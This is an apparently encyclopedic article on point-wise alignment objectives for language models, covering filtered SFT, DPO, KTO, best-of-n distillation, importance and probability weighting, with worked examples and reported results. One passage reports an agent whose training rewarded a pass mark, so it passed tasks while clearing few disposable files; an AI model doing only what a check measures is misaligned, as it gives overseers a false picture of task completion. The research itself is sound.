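# Point-wise alignment objectives for language models: training on individually rated responses, and its limits

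## What is a point-wise alignment objective?

A point-wise alignment objective is a loss function that trains a language model on one response at a time. Each training example consists of a prompt, a response and a rating of that response, and the loss for that example uses no other response to the same prompt. "Alignment" here means the stage of training after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, when developers adjust it to give answers that people, or an automatic check used in their place, judge to be more helpful, accurate or safe. The simplest point-wise method is to collect responses that people rated highly and train the model to reproduce them.

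The usual alternative is a pair-wise objective, whose loss depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, calls pair-wise training the dominant paradigm. However, pair-wise data are harder to collect. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that comparisons generally come from paid raters, while ordinary users can give a thumbs up or thumbs down to a single answer at a much larger scale. Much of the interest in point-wise objectives comes from wanting to use that cheaper feedback.

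### The policy and its log-probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability that it answers prompt x with response y is written π(y|x). For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has π(y|x) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

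Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the product of their probabilities becomes too small to handle easily, so training code works with its logarithm. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is about −1.61 (in natural logarithms) for the three tokens above. Long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities simply because the sum has more terms. Some methods therefore divide by the length, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the result is no longer strictly a probability.

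Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to maximise the log-probability of target responses. The loss for a prompt x with target response y is −log π(y|x), and training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The targets may come from human writers, a stronger model, or the model's own better attempts.

Alignment usually starts from a model that has already gone through a round of SFT. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy π_ref, and measure how far training has moved the model away from it. For a single response the measure is the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when training begins, and it rises to about 0.69 if the response becomes twice as likely. For the whole policy the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the current policy:

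KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

### What the best policy looks like

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a randomly chosen rater would call them good with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The most likely response, B, is decent, but the policy produces the best response, A, only a fifth of the time and the bad one, C, nearly a third of the time. The average chance of a good rating under this policy is 0.56.

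If the rating were all that mattered, the best policy would always answer A. Most alignment methods aim at something more cautious. They take a reward r(x,y), which in the example is the chance of a good rating, and seek the policy with the highest value of the KL-regularised objective:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over responses that the policy itself produces, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying that price. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text on which developers fitted it, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The objective has an exact solution:

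π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the normaliser, the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

With β = 0.2, response A gets a weight of 0.2 × exp(4.5), about 18.0. B gets 0.5 × exp(3.5), about 16.6, and C gets 0.3 × exp(0.5), about 0.5. Dividing each weight by their total, about 35.1, gives the optimal probabilities.

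| Response | Reference probability | Chance of a good rating | Optimum at β = 0.2 | β × log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.61 |

C's probability falls almost to zero, while B keeps nearly half the probability because it was the most likely response under the reference and its reward is not far below A's. The average chance of a good rating rises to 0.79. The KL divergence is 0.41, so the objective is about 0.71, compared with 0.58 for a policy that always answers A and 0.56 for the unchanged reference. The optimum depends strongly on β. At β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18, still close to the reference, and at β = 0.05, A's probability is about 96 per cent.

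Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The classical alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Point-wise and pair-wise losses are mostly attempts to reach the same optimum, or get close to it, more simply.

### Ratings and comparisons, Bradley–Terry and DPO

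Feedback on responses comes in two basic forms, ratings and comparisons. A rating is an absolute judgement of one response, such as a thumbs up, 6 out of 7, or the share of tests that a piece of code passes. A comparison is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another, without indicating whether either is good.

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how they arise. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from the statistics of paired contests. It assigns each response a score r and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference in scores:

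P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a per-prompt offset, a constant added to the score of every response to the same prompt.

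In the pipeline that made reinforcement learning from human feedback well known, developers first fit a separate reward model to comparisons by means of this formula and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), begins by solving the equation for the optimal policy for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · [log π_opt(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

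So at the optimum, β times the log-ratio equals the reward, less an offset that depends on the prompt alone. The last column of the table shows this. In the example β · log Z(x) is about 0.71, and adding 0.71 to 0.19, −0.01 and −0.61 gives back the rewards 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. When this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the two offsets cancel, and the sum that nobody can compute drops out with them. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write h(y) for β times the log-ratio of y, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other one:

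DPO loss = −log σ(h(y_w) − h(y_l))

Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The lowering is a negative gradient, a training signal that makes a given response less likely, which plain SFT on good responses lacks. The size of the step depends on both responses together. It is large when the current policy scores the pair in the wrong order and small when the preferred response already scores much higher.

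### The general point-wise loss

A point-wise loss works on triples (x, y, s), where s is the rating of response y to prompt x. In general form it is

L(π) = E[ℓ(s, log π(y|x), log π_ref(y|x))]

The expectation is over the triples in the data, and ℓ is any function that turns the three quantities into a number to minimise. In SFT on highly rated responses, ℓ is −log π(y|x) if s is above some threshold and zero if it is below. Some point-wise methods add a quantity defined for the prompt or the whole training batch, as KTO does with its reference point, but none compares a response with another response to the same prompt.

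The contrast with DPO is clearest when the point-wise loss uses the same ingredients. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, write down a point-wise loss that treats h(y) as the input to a yes-or-no classifier. A response labelled good contributes −log σ(h(y)) and a response labelled bad contributes −log σ(−h(y)). Given a preferred and a rejected response, the two losses are:

- point-wise: −log σ(h(y_w)) − log σ(−h(y_l))
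- pair-wise: −log σ(h(y_w) − h(y_l))

Both losses fall as the first response's score rises and the second's drops. If the scores go from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2, the pair-wise loss stays at 0.31, but the point-wise loss rises from 1.01 to 2.18. Nearly all of that 2.18 comes from the response labelled bad, whose score is now well above zero. A point-wise loss of this kind has a fixed zero and trains each response's score towards one side of it, regardless of the other responses. A pair-wise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so they can drift up or down together without changing it.

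### The data do not settle the loss

The kind of feedback and the kind of loss are separate decisions. Developers freely convert ratings into comparisons and comparisons into ratings, so they can use either kind of feedback with a point-wise or pair-wise loss.

Preference pairs can be converted into single examples by assuming that every preferred response is desirable and every rejected one undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) uses this assumption, which it calls naive, to turn n pairs into 2n examples. In the running example, three raters who compare A with B, A with C and B with C will most likely prefer A, A and B respectively. A is then labelled desirable twice and C undesirable twice, but B gets one label of each kind. B is labelled undesirable because it lost to A, even though seven raters in ten would have approved of it.

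A finer way to convert comparisons into labels is to average many of them. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, had a reward model compare every pair, and used each response's average probability of winning as its label, a number between 0 and 1. They could then use the same labels in both point-wise and pair-wise losses. Even in a point-wise loss, each label is still relative to the other seven responses rather than an absolute judgement, so a mediocre answer among seven terrible ones will score close to 1.

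The opposite conversion looks easier: take two rated responses to the same prompt and call the one with the higher rating the winner. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, collect cases in which researchers did this although they had numbers to begin with. In one, a team built preference pairs out of numerical ratings by GPT-4; in another, a team turned value estimates from a search procedure into high-value and low-value pairs. Pairing in such cases, Lee and colleagues write, is an "algorithmic choice" and no property of the raw feedback. To study that choice they set two squared losses side by side for a function f that predicts rewards, the first of them point-wise:

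- (f(x,y) − s)²
- ([f(x,y₁) − f(x,y₂)] − [s₁ − s₂])²

Both use the same numbers, but the second ignores any offset that all responses to a prompt share, for instance because the question put every rater in a bad mood.

Squared differences preserve the size of the gap between two ratings. Most pair-wise losses for language models use only the order, so converting ratings into pairs discards that size. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists of ratings, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which an order-only loss treats as identical. Ties produce no pair, and neither does a prompt with only one rated response, which is the usual case when a user gives a thumbs up.

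Researchers also use both point-wise and pairwise losses on the same comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues train every method in their study on preference pairs. They classify a loss as pairwise if it depends on the gap between the two responses, and as point-wise if it treats each response on its own. Cal-DPO, which they list as point-wise, is a hybrid because it adds an absolute target for each response to an ordinary DPO-style difference.

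Either kind of loss can use offline responses, which are fixed before training starts, or on-policy responses, which are sampled from the current model during training.

### Where the names come from

The terms "point-wise" and "pair-wise" come from research on search engines, which have to put a set of documents in order for each query. Researchers were already fitting the ordering function to human judgements around 1990, and in the 2000s this work grew into a field called learning to rank. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) sorted the field's algorithms into three approaches. The pointwise approach predicts the relevance of each document separately, the pairwise approach predicts which of two documents is more relevant, and the listwise approach works on the whole list of results at once.

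That tutorial already distinguishes the judgements from the loss. Assessors may grade documents one by one, compare two, or order the full set, and an algorithm can derive its training labels from judgements of another form. Liu also noted the asymmetry described above, that a simple rule converts grades into pairs but converting pairs into grades is "not straightforward".

*LiPO* made the link to language models explicit. The prompt takes the place of the query, the responses take the place of the documents, and β times the log-ratio serves as the relevance score. The analogy is limited because a search engine only has to order documents that already exist, while a language model has to produce its answers, and the scores in an alignment loss are tied to the probabilities with which it produces them. If every score drifts downwards but the order stays right, a search engine is unaffected,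 but a language model shifts probability to responses that nobody rated.

The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" are also applied to reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise reward model as one that scores a single response and a pairwise one as a model that picks the better of two. These definitions describe the model's output, and a pointwise reward model can still be trained on pairs. The reward model in the classical pipeline scores one response at a time, but developers fit it to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Song uses "point-wise" even more broadly, to include reinforcement learning against such a reward model. An alignment objective is point-wise if the loss used to train the policy does not contain a rival response.

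### The point-wise family

Point-wise methods differ mainly in how they use the rating s. The oldest approach uses it as a filter. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), developers sample responses from a model, keep those that score well and run SFT on them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes two such methods, RAFT and ReST, as "SFT-like". Other methods keep more of the data. Some multiply the log-probability by a weight that depends on the rating. Some put the rating in the input, so that the model learns what good and bad answers look like and users can later request a good one. Still other methods lower the probability of badly rated responses, or fit the log-ratio to the rating as a number. In the table, h is β times the log-ratio, as before, and V is an estimate of the per-prompt offset.

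| Approach | Use of the rating s | Typical loss for one response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keep the response if s is high enough, otherwise drop it | −log π if s passes the threshold, else 0 | RAFT and ReST, in Winata and colleagues |
| Weight | Let better responses count for more | −w(s) · log π, with w(s) ≥ 0 | SFT with a weight on each example |
| Condition | Put s into the input as a label or control token | −log π, given the prompt and s | Conditional SFT, in Ethayarajh and colleagues; SteerLM, in Song |
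| Penalise | Raise good responses and lower bad ones | −log σ(h) if good, −log σ(−h) if bad | KTO and BCO, which use variants of this loss |
| Regress | Fit the log-ratio to s as a number | (s − V − h)² | DRO, in Richemond and colleagues |

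## What does fine-tuning on highly rated responses optimise?

OpenAI trained some of its first instruction-following models by filtering responses, a method it called FeedME. According to OpenAI's model index for researchers, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models came from supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, added that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models. Before OpenAI clarified this in the index, many researchers had assumed that the InstructGPT models sold through its API were trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, the method described in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The next model in the series, text-davinci-003, was trained that way.

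FeedME included a model sample in training only if it was rated 7 out of 7, so samples rated 6 had no effect on training, just like samples rated 1.

### How developers select the responses

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the samples usually come from the model that will be trained. Human labellers, a reward model or an automatic check can rate the responses, and only those that pass a threshold are used for supervised fine-tuning.

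Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, applied this method to mathematics. They sampled four responses to each of 100,000 questions from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and checked the answers automatically. About 140,000 of the 400,000 responses were correct and went into the training set.

Keeping only responses above a score threshold changes the mix of prompts as well as the mix of responses. With four samples per question, a question the model gets right 90% of the time contributes 3.6 examples on average, while one it gets right 5% of the time contributes 0.2. The training set therefore over-represents questions the model can already answer. Best-of-n selection avoids this by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt, however low its score, so every prompt contributes exactly one example.

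### The distribution that SFT approaches

Write a(x,y) for the chance that response y passes the filter. In the running example it is 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The reference policy produces y with probability π_ref(y|x), and y then survives with probability a(x,y), so the share of y among the kept responses is

π_kept(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · a(x,y) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) · a(x,y′)

The average SFT loss on these responses splits into two parts:

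−Σ_y π_kept(y|x) · log π(y|x) = H(π_kept) + KL(π_kept ‖ π)

H is the entropy of the kept responses, which does not depend on π. The KL term is zero only when π equals π_kept. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT therefore converges to π_kept. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the same target for any positive reward, where the reward replaces a. If the samples come from other models, as in FeedME, their distribution replaces π_ref in the formula.

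In the running example, the products are 0.18, 0.35 and 0.03, which sum to 0.56. Dividing each product by the sum gives the new probabilities, 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. A response gains probability whenever its chance of passing is above the average, which is 0.56 here. B's chance is above average, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and it is still about twice as likely as A, although A is better.

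Developers can repeat the process by sampling from the new policy and filtering again. In the ideal case, every round multiplies a response's probability by the same factor a(x,y) and then renormalises.

| Rounds of filtering | A | B | C | Average chance of a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
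| 4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A overtakes B only after the fourth round because the two have similar rewards. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · a(x,y)^k, which is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with reward log a(x,y) and β = 1/k. This reward is only 0.25 higher for A than for B, but 1.95 higher for B than for C. Filtering is therefore good at removing responses that usually fail but slow to choose among those that usually pass.

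When the check always gives the same verdict on the same response, as it does for a mathematical answer, a(x,y) is either 0 or 1. The first round then removes every wrong answer and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. If the fit were perfect, a second round would change nothing. Real models fit imperfectly and generalise between prompts, so in a later round they may solve questions that yielded no correct answer before. Two established methods for reasoning tasks, STaR and ReST-EM, rely on this. *Success Can Still Fail* (Ng and Dodgson, 2026) describes STaR as keeping explanations that lead to correct answers, and ReST-EM as alternating between sampling, pass-or-fail filtering and SFT. Both restart from the original pretrained model each round, so progress carries over only through the selected data.

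Resampling matters because a filter can only reweight responses the sampling model already produces. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues from the loss that training without negative examples keeps the policy close to the source of its data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

### Best-of-n selection and its distillation

Best-of-n has a different target. The best of n draws is y or something worse if all n draws are y or worse. Subtracting the chance that all n are strictly worse than y gives the probability that y itself wins:

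π_n(y|x) = P(r(x,Y) ≤ r(x,y))^n − P(r(x,Y) < r(x,y))^n

Here Y is a single draw from π_ref, and no two responses have the same score. In the running example, suppose a scorer correctly ranks A above B and B above C. With n = 4, A's probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, B's is 0.8⁴ − 0.3⁴, or about 0.40, and C's is about 0.01. One round of best-of-four selection raises A's probability more than four rounds of filtering on single thumbs-up ratings, because the scorer always ranks A above B, whereas the filter usually passes both.

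The KL divergence of this policy from the reference is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. For the policy above, the bound is 0.64 and the true divergence is 0.52. The difference can be much larger. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, best-of-n selects the bad one with probability 1/2^n. The divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts.

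The formula is useful even as an upper bound, because it grows only logarithmically with n. Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-n response beats a single reference response at most n/(n+1) of the time. Intuitively, if all n + 1 responses come from the same model, each is equally likely to be the best. The best of four responses can therefore win at most 80 per cent of the time, and the best of sixteen at most 94 per cent.

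Selecting at inference time requires n samples for every answer. Developers can instead do the selection once, during data collection, and run SFT on the winners. By the argument above, SFT then converges to π_n, and the trained model needs only one sample per answer. Researchers call this distilling best-of-n. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta used best-of-n outputs in this way to fine-tune Llama 2, and several later papers developed other ways to distil best-of-n.

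All of this assumes that the score is right. A learned reward model has errors, and a larger n gives the selection more chances to find a response that the model overrates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer rule, soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks towards zero and the reference policy as β becomes very large. In the paper's analysis and experiments, it reduces the damage from a poor reward model. For large n, the rule approaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, and SFT on the responses it selects has the same limit.

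### A lower bound on expected reward

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty maximises the expected reward directly. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that, with a sparse reward, SFT on filtered responses maximises a lower bound on this objective. The argument has three steps and uses a reward R(x,y), which is 1 if a response passes and 0 if it fails, and the expected reward J(π).

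The first step is importance sampling, a way to compute an average under one distribution from samples of another. Write u(y) for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Then

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x,y) = E_ref[u(y) · R(x,y)]

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. The second step uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u and is an equality only at u = 1. The third step puts this into the formula:

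J(π) ≥ E_ref[R(x,y) · (1 + log u(y))] = E_ref[R(x,y) · log π(y|x)] + constant

The constant does not depend on π. The other term is the average log-probability of the kept responses multiplied by the share of responses that passed, and SFT trains π to increase this term.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without the constant. That version is trivially true, because a log-probability is never positive and an expected reward of this kind is never negative. With the constant, the bound is informative near the reference policy. The table shows its value for four policies in the running example, averaged over the raters' verdicts.

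| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Filtered target | 0.32, 0.63, 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.51, 0.47, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 | −∞ |

The bound equals the expected reward at the reference, where u is 1 for every response. For other policies, it falls below the expected reward by u − 1 − log u for each passing response. This gap is 0.31 if a response is twice as likely as under the reference, 1.40 if it is a tenth as likely, and 6.70 if it is ten times as likely. The filtered target has the highest bound of all policies, so SFT stops there, although two other policies in the table have a higher expected reward. Always answering A has a bound of minus infinity because B and C sometimes pass too, and the SFT loss is infinite for a policy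 that gives zero probability to a response in the training set.

### Importance weighting

Qin and Springenberg's remedy is importance-weighted SFT, or iw-SFT. The idea is to move the point at which the bound is tight. Let q be a recent copy of the policy. One can multiply and divide by q in the first step and apply the inequality to π/q, which is close to 1, instead of π/π_ref. The resulting loss is SFT with a weight on each kept response:

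iw-SFT loss = −[q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · log π(y|x)

Training treats the weight as a constant. The weight starts at 1 everywhere, so the first step is ordinary SFT. It then grows for kept responses whose probability under the model has increased.

In the running example, suppose SFT has reached the filtered target and q is a copy of that policy. The weights on A, B and C are then 1.61, 1.25 and 0.18. With these weights, SFT on the old data has the target 0.40, 0.60 and 0.01, the same as after a second round of filtering. The match is exact because multiplying π_ref · a by q/π_ref gives q · a. Importance weighting therefore imitates a new round of sampling without new samples. But it cannot supply responses that the old data lack, and the ratio becomes erratic when a response has hundreds of tokens. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tests iw-SFT as a baseline, applies the weights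 token by token and clips them to between 0.2 and 1.8, following the original settings.

Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 66.7 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. It scored far lower in other groups' runs, with 17.6 per cent in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* and at best 16.5 per cent in Wu and colleagues' tests. Scores on this exam depend heavily on the starting model and the data, so comparing iw-SFT with SFT under the same set-up gives better evidence about the loss. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics tests, iw-SFT had a higher average than SFT on four of five models. Zhu and colleagues found no benefit on medical questions, where iw-SFT averaged 33.0 and SFT 33.4. In their implementation, iw-SFT also took 8.3 hours, compared with about half an hour for SFT.

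### Probability weighting

Wu and colleagues instead trace the problem to the gradient of the SFT loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target. This gradient is −∇p/p, so SFT divides the gradient of the probability by the probability. At p = 0.5 this doubles the gradient, and at p = 0.01 it multiplies it by 100. Viewed as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, SFT gives a reward of 1/p for an exact match with the target, which is very large when p is small. They argue that this makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare targets.

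Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying the loss on each token by the model's current probability p of that token, treating the multiplier as a constant. The gradient becomes −∇p, so DFT maximises the probability instead of its logarithm. DFT therefore pushes unlikely tokens up much less than SFT does. For a target token with probability 0.1, SFT pushes up the token's raw score with strength 0.90 and DFT with strength 0.09.

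Weighting has to happen token by token. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting by the probability of the whole response, but these probabilities are so small that the model hardly learned. Its average score was 15.8, compared with 15.9 before training and 31.6 with token-level weighting.

DFT also has a different target from SFT. SFT maximises the average log-probability of the kept responses, which is highest when the policy reproduces their whole distribution, while DFT maximises their average probability, which is highest when the policy always gives the most common one. Applied to whole responses in the running example, DFT would always answer B, with an expected reward of 0.70 against 0.73 for SFT. In practice DFT is applied to single tokens, where it favours the most frequent continuation at each point. This helps if the less frequent continuations are mostly noise and does harm if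 they are what the model needs to learn. DFT gives less weight to responses that are unlikely under the model. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes the second case, arguing that such responses deserve more weight when they are likely under an expert, because the model has yet to learn them.

### Tests of probability weighting

In the first experiments, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, and DFT beat SFT on all five. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3 over five benchmarks before training, 23.6 after SFT and 37.2 after DFT. DFT kept its advantage at all four learning rates tested, so a poor choice of learning rate for SFT doesn't explain it. On a better set of solutions, written by a strong reasoning model and checked for correctness, DFT's lead on the 1.5B model narrowed from 13.6 points to 9.0. Some of SFT's weakness on the original set therefore probably came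 from fitting poor data too closely.

DFT also outperformed ordinary SFT on filtered data. Both methods used the same 140,000 correct responses, sampled from the model itself, and differed only in the loss. SFT reached 24.0 and DFT 35.4. However, the evaluation sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which does not sharpen the model's token probabilities. This favours a loss that sharpens them during training, so the gap might be smaller at a lower temperature.

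Wu and colleagues already reported an exception on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, where SFT raised accuracy and DFT lowered it. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gave a general account of such exceptions by comparing the −p loss, essentially DFT, with the usual −log p on eight models and 27 benchmarks. It also measured how much probability a model gave to the training targets before fine-tuning. This probability was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for puzzles in which the model must read words drawn in text characters. The −p loss performed clearly better than −log p in mathematics, performed roughly the same in medicine and failed completely on the puzzles.

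| Test | Before training | SFT | DFT or −p loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| Code (HumanEval), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| Factual questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Text-drawing puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | Li and colleagues |
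| Code, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | Zhu and colleagues |

The two rows on code fit the same pattern. DFT helped a model specialised in code and hurt an older general model. The training data in the Qwen row also resembles FeedME's, since it consisted of the highest-rated response to each of 10,000 prompts. Plain SFT on those responses made the model worse at code.

Li and colleagues also tested what causes the gain in mathematics by keeping the ordinary −log p loss but skipping every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. This did about as well as −p on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging 38.2 against 36.5 for −p. Most of DFT's benefit in mathematics therefore seems to come from ignoring surprising tokens rather than from exactly how it weights the rest. In a controlled test on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*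 (2026) found that DFT could beat SFT when the data were too hard for their quantity, but had limited capacity to fit highly complex data.

### Anchoring, and what happens over many rounds

DFT takes its weights from the model being trained, so a token that becomes more likely also gets a larger weight, and the gap between likely and unlikely tokens grows. *PriFT* (2026) measured this effect and found that DFT moves the model further from its pretrained state than plain SFT does, pushing the probabilities of favoured tokens close to 1. It proposes taking the weights from a frozen pretrained model instead.

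Zhu and colleagues keep DFT's weights and add a penalty. Their anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) minimises

DFT loss + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

with λ around 0.05 to 0.1 and the starting model as reference. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the KL-regularised objective. It is large when the policy gives little probability to tokens that the starting model considers likely, so it discourages the policy from dropping them. On medical questions with 10,000 training examples, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4 before training, 33.4 with SFT, 29.2 with DFT and 42.0 with ASFT. SFT with the same kind of penalty but no weighting reached only 31.0. The gains elsewhere were smaller. ASFT scored 27.0 on code against SFT's 26.4, and in mathematics with 30,000 examples it was half a point behind DFT. Keeping a second model in memory also more than doubled memory use, although a version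 that trains only a small set of added weights avoided most of this cost and kept most of the accuracy.

Ng and Dodgson tested these losses under repeated filtering. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, had to clean up a file system. An attempt passed if it removed at least 5 per cent of the disposable files, left protected files alone and kept the system working. In each round, they trained a fresh set of added weights on the passing attempts from up to three recent rounds, together with a fixed set of 500 examples. They ran each method from three different starting datasets.

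| Loss | Success after round 6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2% | All runs stopped by round 8 for lack of passing attempts |
| SFT with KL penalty | 3.0% | All runs stopped by round 8 for lack of passing attempts |
| DFT | 22.2% | Two of three runs reached round 10, averaging 40.8% |
| ASFT | 61.5% | All runs reached round 10, averaging 92.3% |

In the ideal calculation, filtering can never lower the success rate, because each round gives more probability to responses with an above-average chance of passing. The collapse of SFT must therefore come from how the model fits a finite set of examples and what it generalises from them. In a further experiment that supports this, Ng and Dodgson used the other losses to fit new models to the data that DFT had collected by round 6. Success rose from 22.2 per cent to 54.2 per cent with SFT and 66.8 per cent with ASFT, so the data were useful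 even though the model that collected them was weak. These results cover one model and one task, and earlier work with a similar protocol but different settings found that SFT improved over the rounds.

Successful filtering can also narrow what a model does. In one run that had switched from DFT to ASFT, the number of test tasks the agent passed rose from 80 to 187 out of 200 in a single round, while the number of distinct scripts it wrote fell from 190 to 22. A pass mark also doesn't reward doing more than the minimum. A model trained with ASFT on the data that ASFT had collected by round 6 passed 61.5 per cent of the tasks but cleared only 18.2 per cent of the disposable files on average. A model trained on the same data with SFT and the KL penalty passed only 38.5 per cent of the tasks but cleared 26.3 per cent of the files.

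## Why does imitating preferred responses say so little about which response is better?

A developer who has comparisons instead of ratings can still use SFT by training on the preferred response in each pair and dropping the rejected one. This often serves as a first stage before DPO, and some researchers use it as an alignment method by itself. It makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that wins comparisons. But the loss doesn't include the rejected responses, so the model learns little about how the preferred responses differ from them.

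### What the loss leaves out

Suppose a rater prefers A to B in the running example. The winner-only loss is −log π(A|x). It would be the same if A had beaten C, even though B is a decent response and C is a bad one. The DPO losses for the two comparisons differ because one contains h(A) − h(B) and the other contains h(A) − h(C).

Leaving out the loser also changes what a training step does to the other responses. Suppose A, B and C are the only options and each has a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Starting from the reference policy, a small step on −log π(A|x) changes the raw scores of A, B and C in proportion to +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. B's score drops most because B is more likely than C, and it drops just as much if the rater compared A with C and never saw B. A DPO step on "A beat C" raises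 A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged.

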